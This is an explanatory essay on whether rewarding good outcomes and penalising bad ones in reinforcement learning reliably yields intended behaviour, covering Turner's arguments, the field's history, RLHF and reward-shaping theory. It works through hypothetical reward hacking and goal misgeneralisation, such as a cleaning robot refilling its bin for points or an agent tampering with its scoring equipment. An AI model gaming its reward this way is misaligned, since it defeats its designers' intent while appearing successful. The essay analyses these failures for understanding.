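# Does rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones reliably produce the intended behaviour?

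## The question and the argument from practice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Engineers let the system act, give high scores to results they like and low or negative scores to results they dislike, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. They have used the method to build programs that play board games and control robots, and AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots. Most engineers choose the scores in the obvious way, rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones. This practice is so common that its popularity can look like proof that it works. Whether it does what its users want is a separate question from how much its popularity proves.

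### A robot that clears rubbish

Suppose a robot clears rubbish from offices. Its designers give it 1 point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin and take away 10 points for each object it breaks. These numbers are its rewards, and a negative reward is a penalty. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement based on its sensor readings. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, in which case researchers call the method deep reinforcement learning.

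Training goes in rounds. The robot works through an episode, say ten minutes in one room, while a computer logs each situation, action and reward. An algorithm then changes the network's values slightly, so that actions that led to more reward become more probable in similar situations. The main difference from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples of right answers, is that nobody shows the robot the correct movement. The robot has to try a good action by chance before training can make it more probable.

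What counts is the total over the episode, which researchers call the return. A hasty policy that bins twelve pieces of rubbish and knocks over one vase earns 12 − 10 = 2. A careful policy that bins seven and breaks nothing earns 7, so training favours care. The ranking depends on the size of the penalty: at 3 points per breakage, haste would win by 9 to 7. Designers often discount later rewards as well, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

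G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a piece of rubbish that the robot bins ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return instead of 1.

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the possible positions of the robot, the rubbish and the vases), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | a, s) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. In the version in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent initially knows only which states and actions are possible, and must learn the probabilities and rewards by acting.

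These quantities all differ from what the designers care about, which is tidy offices and intact belongings, next year as well as this month, in buildings they have never visited. That is the intended behaviour, and the reward is a formula they hope will produce it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a theoretical paper, illustrates the distinction with two characters. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, which Bob, a learning agent, must learn from the reward alone.

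### Turner's concession and his footnote

Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) contains both a case for the practice and a reason to doubt it. Turner, who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, criticises a particular plan for making AI systems safe. Designers would write a very exact scoring rule for what people want, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about scoring well by that rule. Researchers call finding a good enough rule outer alignment, and getting the AI to adopt it inner alignment. Turner thinks both are extremely hard and neither is necessary.

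Late in the essay he debates an imaginary defender of the plan, whom he calls A-Outer. A-Outer says we obviously want to reward an agent for good things, like making someone smile, and penalise it for bad things, like hurting people. A-Outer adds that this way of thinking has been "historically, empirically useful" for getting good behaviour out of AI.

Turner argues strongly against outer alignment in his reply, but he agrees that, all else equal, it is better to reward the obviously good and penalise the obviously bad. He calls this an important part of the best current guess about what to do. He rejects only the idea that the reward must represent what the designer wants. On his account, reward shapes the network as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel need not look like the statue. His example is a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and begins by giving it a treat for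 lifting its front paws. The trainer rewards the lifted paws only because this leads to standing.

Turner also accuses the other side of a motte and bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The modest claim is the one he has just granted. The bold claim is that designers should find a reward that expresses human values, that no system could reasonably game, and that still gives sensible scores far outside ordinary human experience. Among his arguments against it is that brilliant people have spent years on simple-sounding goals, such as producing diamonds or duplicating a strawberry, without finding such a reward for any of them. He counts this as weak evidence. He also argues that any scoring procedure has to run on real equipment, so an agent able to reach that equipment could push the score above whatever good behaviour earns.

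For the rubbish robot, the modest claim is only that +1 and −10 will work better than scores that ignore the rubbish and the vases. The bold claim would require a formula that stayed correct even when a far cleverer robot searched for every possible way to collect points. Success with the rubbish robot is poor evidence that the formula would work for the cleverer one.

In a later exchange, A-Outer points out that one can train a chess program by rewarding wins, without any theory of which chess skills to encourage. Turner calls the example quite good, since everything on a chessboard is visible and a computer can check who has won. But he asks how anyone would know that scoring outcomes by their goodness is also the right approach to artificial general intelligence. As far as he can tell, the idea entered alignment research for some reason other than being the most efficient way to understand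 training. In a footnote, he writes that practitioners do tend to reward good things and penalise bad ones, and that the prevalence of this is "some evidence" that it helps to produce policies that do what one wants. He thinks this evidence is "tamped down somewhat" because the idea of optimising reward was prevalent in theory well before deep reinforcement learning took off. The idea dates back to the control theory of the 1950s, and modern practitioners probably kept the focus they inherited.

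The argument from practice is that rewarding good outcomes must work, since so many practitioners do it. The inheritance objection is that they would probably do it even if it didn't work, because older theory taught them to think of learning as maximising reward.

Much of Turner's evidence that researchers inherited the assumption concerns how they talk about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from July 2022, he quotes prominent works on reinforcement learning that describe the agent's job as maximising reward. He says that most practitioners, as far as he can tell, treat reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, and that he had believed something similar himself, despite his doctoral training. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* lends some independent support. It describes reward's power to express goals as a "backdrop assumption" of the field and takes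 only first steps toward studying it systematically. If that description is fair, researchers relied on the assumption before they examined it carefully.

Shared vocabulary makes it plausible that engineers inherited the habit, but does not show that they would have kept it if their robots had gone on smashing vases. Turner also mentions reward shaping, which fits the theory badly because designers add rewards for intermediate steps, like the treat for lifted paws. So practitioners do stop treating reward as a statement of final goals when they see an advantage in doing so. Convenience may also explain part of the habit's popularity, since designers can often say what result they want far more easily than how to get it. Someone who could never program a robot hand to grip a paper cup can still count the cups in a bin.

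### What popularity can show

A small calculation makes the dispute more exact. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses, here that the practice works and that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if it works) / P(evidence if it does not)

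Suppose the practice would be common with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.3 if it did not. Its popularity would then be evidence that it works, by a ratio of 3 to 1. Inheritance raises the lower number, because people who all learned the same theory as students will continue the practice whether or not it works. If 0.3 becomes 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, about 1.1 to 1, and popularity is almost no evidence that the practice works. That is a larger reduction than Turner's own "somewhat" suggests, and a rise to 0.5 might fit that word better.

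| Illustrative case | Probability of the evidence if the practice works | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Probability that it works, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, no inheritance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Popularity, mild inheritance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Popularity, strong inheritance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| A successful measured trial | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

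Even if the objection is entirely right, it shows only that the practice's popularity is not evidence that it works. It gives no reason to think the practice fails. Popularity would count against the practice only if it were more common where it fails than where it works, and inheritance gives no reason to expect that.

The last row of the table adds evidence from a direct trial. Suppose an engineer trains twenty robots with the +1 and −10 rewards, sends them into rooms, counts the rubbish and the broken vases, and gets a good result that is eight times as probable if the practice works as if it does not. The engineer may have learned about rewards from a professor who learned about them from a control theorist, but that does not affect how many vases broke. If the trial and the popularity of the practice are treated as independent evidence, the combined odds are 24 to 1 without inheritance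 and 9 to 1 with strong inheritance. Starting from even odds, those are probabilities of 96% and 90%. Strong inheritance removes nearly all the evidence from popularity, but it lowers the combined probability only slightly because most of the evidence comes from the trial.

An inherited theory could still distort the record of measurements indirectly, because researchers who all start from it may run many experiments with rewards for outcomes and few with anything else. Their results would then provide much evidence on whether the practice can work, but little on whether an alternative, such as imitation of human demonstrations or hand-written rules, would have worked better. Popularity is a poor guide to that comparison, since a method that came first and does well enough can spread as widely as the best one. Whether the practice works, whether it beats the alternatives, and whether its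 popularity is evidence for either are therefore separate questions.

### What "reliably" means, and three ways to fail

A single good robot shows that rewards and penalties can produce the intended behaviour, but not that they do so reliably. The practice is reliable if competent designers, using it on tasks for which they would normally choose it, usually get what they intended, from one training run to the next and in use as well as in training. How often counts as "usually" depends on the stakes. Breaking one cup per hundred rooms is acceptable for an office-cleaning robot, but a surgical robot would need a much lower error rate.

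Reliability in this sense does not require good conduct in every conceivable situation. Turner doubts that any human has ever met that standard, and he worries that some attempts to train an AI to meet it could make a well-behaved system worse. The definition also allows designers to test and correct their rewards, but if they need fifty attempts to find one that works, their success is partly due to the testing.

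The practice can fall short in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest failure is that the robot learns nothing useful. At the start of training its arm flails, and if no rubbish falls into the bin, the algorithm has no rewarded behaviour to strengthen. Penalties can make matters worse. Suppose that early in training the robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts to pick something up and breaks something in 5%. An attempt then brings 0.1 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.4 points on average, while standing still brings 0. Training may well produce a robot that stands still, although a skilled robot could score far more.

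In other cases the robot learns very well, but the reward measures the wrong thing. If the designers install a sensor that counts objects as they drop into the bin, a robot can earn a point per object all day by emptying the bin onto the floor and refilling it. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* notes that it is hard to specify exactly which behaviour is desirable, and that a stand-in for the true reward may overlook side effects. The rubbish robot's score, for example, has no term for noise or for a blocked fire exit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe another common flaw, in which people mix their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward for reaching it. A designer who rewards the robot for opening the lid of the bin, because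 rubbish cannot go in otherwise, may get a robot that opens the lid repeatedly without putting any rubbish in.

Finally, even if the reward is right throughout training, the behaviour can carry over wrongly to new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a human inspector correctly checks every item in the bin, but all the rubbish in the training rooms is crumpled white paper. Then "bin the rubbish" and "bin the white paper" earn the same points. If the robot learns the second rule, it throws away somebody's handwritten notes in its first real office. Turner gives a similar case, in which an AI gets a reward whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The rewards fit "touch a metal disk" just as well, and a policy that learned that rule would also go for silver coins. Turner regards controlling how an AI generalises from its training as the bottleneck of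 alignment.

One can tell a faulty measure from a faulty carry-over by checking how the training reward would have scored the unwanted behaviour. The bin sensor would have rewarded the emptying and refilling, so the measure was at fault. The inspector would have docked points for the handwritten notes, so the reward was sound and the policy had learned a different rule from it.

The failures also differ in how soon people notice them, which affects how strongly a practice's popularity suggests that it works. If a robot learns nothing, its designers lose a few weeks and then drop or change the method. A practice that usually failed this way would struggle to stay popular, even with a distinguished history, so 0.3 seems a fair rough estimate of the chance that it would. A robot that refills its own bin scores very well, and the problem may go unnoticed until someone watches it work. A robot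 that has learned to favour white paper may pass every test its makers think of. People could keep using a practice out of habit for years despite failures like these, so an estimate of 0.8 is much more plausible for them.

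## Where the practice came from

Turner's inheritance objection depends on the claim that modern practitioners took the habit of optimising reward from the control theory of the 1950s. The documents partly support this, since reinforcement learning got much of its mathematics from control theory, including the standard aim of maximising a discounted return. But psychologists had described how rewards and punishments change behaviour decades earlier, and engineers had built machines on that principle before anyone defined a Markov decision process. The researchers who revived the method around 1980 started from a theory about nerve cells.

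### Controllers that minimise a cost

Engineers began to speak of "optimal control" in the late 1950s. They meant the problem of designing a controller that makes some measure of a system's behaviour as small or as large as possible, and they called the measure a cost or a performance index. For an autopilot, it might combine how far the aircraft strays from its course with how hard the autopilot works the rudder:

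J = Σ (xₜ² + ρuₜ²)

Here xₜ is the distance from the course at step *t*, uₜ is the rudder movement, and ρ is the weight the engineer gives to rudder movement relative to straying. The best controller has the lowest J. A cost is a reward with the opposite sign, as Knox notes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, so minimising J is the same as maximising a return of −J.

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a general method for solving such problems and called it dynamic programming. In its simplest form, the calculation starts at the last decision and finds the best action for every possible state. It then moves back one step, finds the best action given what will follow, and continues to the first decision. In 1957 Bellman introduced the Markov decision process, a version of these problems with chance events and separate time steps. Ronald Howard added policy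 iteration in 1960. His method starts with any policy, calculates the return it would bring from each state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch improves the return.

These methods involved little learning. The engineer supplied every probability and every cost, and the calculation produced a finished policy before the controller took its first action. To use Howard's method on the rubbish robot, its designers would have to work out how likely each arm movement was to knock over each vase. The calculation would include the −10 for a breakage without the robot having to break anything. Engineers could therefore learn from control theory to look for the policy with the best total, but they could learn much less from it about how to improve a machine by rewarding it when it does well.

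### Cats, matchboxes and a falling pole

That idea came from the study of animals. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, recounts how the psychologist Edward Thorndike's experiments on how cats learn led him to the law of effect in the 1890s. According to the law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought it satisfaction in a given situation, and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike later concluded that punishment weakened a response much less dependably than reward strengthened one.

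Most of the machines that followed nevertheless used both reward and punishment. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that would fill gaps in its instructions with random choices. A pain signal would cancel all its provisional choices, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little to develop the design, but others had been building electrical maze-solving machines on similar lines since the 1930s. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a network that learned from rewards, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue machine of the same general kind in his doctoral thesis. All this came before Bellman's 1957 paper on Markov decision processes.

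Donald Michie's MENACE, built from matchboxes in the early 1960s, learned to play noughts and crosses through reward and penalty alone. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads, with a different colour for each possible move. On MENACE's turn, the operator took the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made that move. After a loss, the operator kept out the beads drawn during the game, which made those moves less likely in future. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

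Suppose a box holds two green beads and two red ones, so that MENACE makes the green move half the time. If green leads to a win, the operator adds three green beads, and the chance of green rises to 71%. If green leads to a loss, the operator removes one green bead, and the chance falls to 33%. The operator needs to know who won, but not which moves were good. Michie used no table of probabilities and did not calculate the best possible policy. A win also rewards any bad moves made along the way, and it takes many games to average that out. Minsky named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

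The practice nearly disappeared from research on artificial intelligence in the 1960s and 1970s, which suggests that habit alone could not keep it going. Andrew Barto, who later helped to revive it, gives part of the reason in a 2019 article, *Reinforcement Learning*. Many researchers thought they were studying trial and error when they were studying supervised learning. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, for example, compared their 1960 learning rule to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error, although the rule learned from correct answers. Much of Turner's evidence concerns how researchers talk about reward, and this history affects how much weight to give it, because researchers in these decades kept talking about trial and error while mostly doing something else.

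In 1973 Widrow returned to learning from success and failure, working with Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra. They called it "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. After a success, their system adjusted itself as if its decisions had been the correct answers, and after a failure as if they had been wrong. It learned to play blackjack this way, but Widrow did not pursue the method much further.

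The lasting revival began with A. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who proposed that each neuron is a hedonist, seeking its own version of pleasure and avoiding its own version of pain. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to judge whether the theory had merit. Barto joined it in 1977, followed by his student Richard Sutton. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Barto explains that they were struck by Klopf's view that the overriding goal was to make certain quantities as large as possible. Many physiologists thought of living things as keeping quantities in balance, and most machine-learning methods drove an error towards zero. Barto and Sutton took Klopf's view to mean that a learning system should maximise the sum of its rewards over time.

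Turner traces the idea of maximising total reward to control theory, but it reached the founders of the modern field through a speculative theory of the brain. Control theory later gave it a precise form. This history is awkward for a simple version of the inheritance objection.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart, a task Michie and R. A. Chambers had set a learning machine in 1968. The program got no reward for balancing, only a penalty when it failed. Many pushes came before each failure, so the penalty alone did not show which ones were to blame. The program therefore had two parts, an actor that chose which way to push and a critic that learned to predict the coming penalty. Changes in the critic's prediction served as immediate feedback on each push. If the prediction worsened from −0.2 to −0.5 after a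 push to the left, for instance, the actor became less likely to push left in that situation.

### How the two lines met

By then, the two lines of work had been closely related for a quarter of a century but had little contact. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that improved by playing against itself. It adjusted its score for each position to match the scores of positions likely to follow, which is the basic operation of dynamic programming. Barto and his colleagues searched but found no reference by Samuel to Bellman's work, or by Bellman to Samuel's. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this surprised him more than anything else about the connection. He suspects that researchers in artificial intelligence and control engineering had too little to do with each other.

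Chris Watkins did the most to join the lines, and he describes how it happened in *Turing Award 2025*, a note congratulating Barto and Sutton on their prize. In 1987 he was working for Philips in England, having left Cambridge without finishing his doctorate, and the company sent him to a conference in California. He interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one about the pole. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home. He could not connect the algorithm with anything else he had read, and he compares it to a small island that had risen from the sea on its own.

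Watkins thought some theory must explain why it worked, and in the company library he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Its methods required the person doing the calculation to know the whole decision process in advance. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside the process and had to discover it one state at a time. He decided to treat reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done bit by bit, from experience. His thesis of May 1989, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced Q-learning, which estimates the future return from taking each action in each state. Barto examined the thesis, and later that year he, Sutton and Watkins published two papers explaining the earlier methods in terms of Markov decision processes.

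In this case a working program came first, and a researcher then found the control theory that explained it. But Ian Witten had already combined trial and error with Markov decision processes in a 1977 paper, which Barto and Sutton came across in 1981 as they were finishing the design they used for the pole. Paul Werbos had also argued for a similar connection. The fullest accounts come from the participants, many years later, although the publication dates are consistent with these accounts. Agostinelli (2018) likewise traces the field to two sources, the study of animal behaviour and the search for efficient solutions to optimal control problems.

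After 1989 the influence reversed. Barto writes in Communications of the ACM that researchers in his group deliberately studied the links with control theory, partly to "speak the language" of established subjects and so interest the experts in them. They also wanted to know what their own methods could add. In 1998 Sutton and Barto published the field's standard textbook, which defined the problem as a Markov decision process. Turner's description is fair for people who entered the field after that. Before they had trained anything, they learned to think of an agent as something that maximises expected return.

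### A similar signal in the brain

Some evidence for learning from reward arose independently of engineering. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in how the brain handles reward. The neurons fired in bursts when an animal got an unexpected reward. Once the animal had learned that a cue came before the reward, the burst moved to the cue and the response to the reward itself faded.

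In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern closely matches a quantity in Sutton's learning algorithms called the temporal-difference error. It measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the learner predicted a moment ago:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the predicted future reward, and *r* is the reward that has just arrived. With a reward of 1 and no discounting (γ = 1), the formula gives these values:

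| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the animal has learned the cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| The cue appears after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| The juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Little change |
| The predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Activity drops |

Brains evolved without Bellman's mathematics, so if they and computer programs both adjust behaviour by comparing reward with prediction, the method probably has some merit apart from its academic history. But the two cases are less independent than they may look. Sutton and Barto had developed their algorithms partly as models of animal conditioning, which made the algorithms more likely to resemble what animal brains do. Barto (1990) was still drawing exact parallels between models of behaviour and computer procedures. Dayan had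 also worked on reinforcement learning before he turned to the recordings; he worked with Watkins on the proof that Q-learning converges.

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine bursts cause learning. A 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, which Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to showing this. The researchers triggered dopamine neurons in mice whenever a group of other neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the mice produced that pattern more and more often. This is good evidence that a reward signal can strengthen the neural activity that comes before it. Barto adds that the study does not settle whether Klopf was right that single neurons follow the law of effect.

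The findings also provide little evidence about intended behaviour, because nobody designed the brain's rewards with an intention that one could check. The nearest equivalent is reproductive success, and people pursue many other things. Turner uses this point against the assumption that a trained system will want its reward. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, an act that past rewards may have helped to make possible but that secures no reward for him. He also cites a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode that doctors had implanted to relieve pain. She pressed the button for whole days and neglected her family and her health. The dopamine research is therefore much stronger evidence that rewards change behaviour than that they change it in the direction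 a designer would choose.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is a strong modern version of the formal aim inherited from control theory. It is the claim that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field. The other two are that researchers should focus on modelling environments more than agents, and that learning is a search that can stop once it finds a solution. They trace this last assumption partly to the Markov decision process. Every such process has at least one optimal policy, so researchers who use the model tend to look for one.

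They object that the hypothesis holds only for certain kinds of goals. Drawing on a proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues, they explain that a reward can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, a person must be able to rank any two outcomes, rank them consistently, keep the same ranking when the same third possibility is mixed into both, and treat no outcome as so good or bad that no change in probability could offset it. The fifth is that later outcomes must be weighted by a fixed discount.

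Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Abel and colleagues mention happiness and justice, which some philosophers think cannot be measured on one scale. Attitudes to risk are another difficulty. Suppose one rubbish robot scores 7 every day, while another scores 14 on half the days and 0 on the rest. Both have an expected return of 7, so a system that maximises expected return ranks them equally. An office manager who wants dependable cleaning would prefer the first robot, but adding up rewards step by step does not capture that preference.

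Despite its title, the paper does not ask the field to give up rewards. It says the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since its originators proposed it as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best results. It recommends that researchers learn what the five conditions require and stay open to other ways of stating goals. The criticism counts against the bold claim that Turner attacks, that a reward should express everything the designer wants. It weakens the modest claim much less, because MENACE could get better at noughts and crosses without Michie's beads representing every human purpose.

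### What language models inherited

AI companies applied the same mathematics to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to score well with it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to psychology, by way of the law of effect, and the tools for maximising it to control theory. Success in control theory usually has a clear meaning, such as using as little energy as possible, but there is no such clear measure of a good answer to a question about grief or politics.

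Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF kept several assumptions that were safer in control problems, including that any preference can be expressed as a number, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that an optimal solution exists. Rewards in control problems are also stable, whereas people change their minds, and in a reward model many people's wishes have to be combined into one function. The researchers warn that these leftover assumptions can become blind spots.

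Their account supports Turner's view better than any other history of the field, because it traces particular ideas from one technology to another. But it is a conceptual history and does not measure whether any of these assumptions made a model behave worse. They also credit Widrow and Hoff's 1960 work with the idea of estimating the utility still to come, which looks doubtful. Bellman was already using such estimates in the mid-1950s, and Barto points out that Widrow and Hoff's rule learned from correct answers.

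RLHF also broke with tradition. Where nobody could write a good reward by hand, its engineers trained a model to supply one. Knox thinks the result is not a reward function in the normal sense. The mathematics came from control theory, but in a later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that people who use RLHF mostly aim to raise a model's measured performance on specific skills. A company that measures those skills can find out when an inherited method is not working on them.

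### What practitioners kept and what they dropped

Reinforcement learning researchers have abandoned several inherited methods that failed in practice. One was classical dynamic programming's repeated passes through every possible state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Barto's group calculated in the 1990s that a single pass would take the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon instead learned from more than a million games against itself, concentrating on positions that came up in play, and played nearly as well as the best humans.

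Classical methods also required a complete list of probabilities. Barto's student Robert Crites trained controllers for four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building without such a list. Barto tried to write it out but couldn't, because the probabilities emerged from too many interacting parts of the simulation. After 60,000 simulated hours of operation, the controllers beat the best rules the group knew of, though only in simulation.

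Practitioners also depart from the theory of rewards. The leading textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not their ideas about how to achieve it. Yet Knox reports that 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars added rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight such papers that he and his colleagues examined closely, only two acknowledged doing so. When they surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at what it did, and changed the reward if they disliked the result. In the theory, the reward defines the problem, so an unwelcome solution is no reason to change it. These experts treated the reward more as Turner does, as a tool for shaping the policy.

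The historical evidence therefore supports Turner on the formal aim, because modern practitioners did inherit the habit of describing every task as maximising expected return. The habit of rewarding success and punishing failure is older and came mainly from psychology and common sense. The objection could still apply to it, since engineers can inherit a mistake from Thorndike as easily as from Bellman. But researchers let this practice lapse for most of two decades and resumed it when they thought it offered something supervised learning did not, which inertia alone does not easily explain. In the earlier calculation, 0.5 is thus more plausible than 0.8 for the chance that the practice would be common even if it did not work.

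The higher figure may still be right for failures that are hard to detect. For example, if a reward model averages the conflicting preferences of two groups of users, the language model may still score well on every test its developers run.

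## What reward does to a policy in theory

Reinforcement learning took from control theory a vocabulary and some proofs that, under certain conditions, a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Those conditions can hold for problems small enough to fit in a table, but they mostly fail for neural networks. If they held for the systems engineers now train, the inheritance objection would matter much less, because engineers would have inherited a good reason for the practice as well as the practice itself.

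### Guarantees for small problems

Bellman's method gives each state a value, V(s), which is the largest expected return available from that state onwards. His optimality equation says that the values of neighbouring states must fit together:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | a, s) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over actions. A state's value is the most that any action can bring, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

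Suppose the rubbish robot faces a paper cup behind a vase, and the episode ends when the cup is in the bin. If the robot reaches over the vase, it bins the cup at once but has a 20% chance of breaking the vase, so reaching over is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. If it goes round the vase, it earns nothing on that step but can bin the cup safely on the next. With γ = 0.9, going round is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the best policy is to go round.

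Value iteration finds such answers by starting with a guess for every state, say 0, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to the whole table. After one sweep, the position beside the cup has its correct value of 1, but the starting position still has 0. The second sweep uses that value of 1 to give the starting position 0.9, and further sweeps change nothing. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, fifty sweeps reduce the largest error to at most about half a per cent of its original size.

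Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Watkins's Q-learning does without them by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and correcting it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, which controls how far one experience moves the estimate. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that learning can correct any starting estimate, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of random errors shrinks to zero. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

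This is a strong result, but it applies only to the reward, which may not match what the designers intended. If they install the faulty bin sensor, Q-learning will find the policy of emptying and refilling the bin as reliably as it would have found good cleaning with a working sensor.

The requirement to try every action in every state is also severe. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would carry the drug's value back, state by state, until the best policy was to travel there and take it. People can avoid this by never trying the drug, and a robot that tried every action everywhere would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the convergence theorems do not apply to real-world agents. That may be a little too strong, since a robot can come close to the best policy without testing every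 foolish action, though the theorems do not guarantee that it will.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Many designers add rewards for intermediate steps, against the textbooks' advice. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when they can do so without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Each move from *s* to *s′* then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

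F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is that the bonuses cancel when one adds them up over an episode with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This holds if the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, or if the episode never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to 0. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

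This would stop the robot from repeatedly opening the bin lid for points. Suppose the designers replace its reward for opening with a potential of 1 for an open lid and 0 for a closed one. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 for opening the lid and receives a penalty of 1 for closing it. The closing comes one step later, so discounting reduces the penalty to 0.9, and the robot gains nothing from the cycle.

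Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some problem. A designer who knows the problem well may still choose another kind of bonus that is harmless there, but cannot count on it being harmless in other problems.

The theorem concerns only the best policies. How fast a robot will learn and what it will do when half-trained are matters for experiments. The theorem shows that two sets of rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour. A single reward therefore does not always measure how good that step is, which fits Turner's picture of reward as a tool. But the return, or total reward, still ranks policies exactly as before, so the theorem is equally compatible with the usual view that the return defines the goal.

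### Reward as a weight on a change

Q-learning estimates future reward and derives a policy from the estimates. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, in 1992, and engineers train many language models with later methods based on it.

Let θ stand for all the adjustable values in the network and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. The aim is to raise the expected return J, which is the return G(τ) of each possible episode τ multiplied by the probability of that episode:

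J = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. The rules of calculus give ∇P = P∇log P, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over episodes, which a computer can estimate by running the policy. The probability of an episode is a long product of the policy's choices and the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses drop out because they do not depend on θ. The robot can therefore learn without anyone knowing how easily vases fall. The result, which *On Policy Gradients* (2019) calls the likelihood-ratio gradient, leads to this update after each episode:

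θ ← θ + αG Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each ∇log π term is a change to θ that would make an action the robot took more probable in that situation. Reward enters the calculation only through the return, which multiplies this change. A return of 2 moves θ twice as far as a return of 1, and a negative return moves it in the opposite direction.

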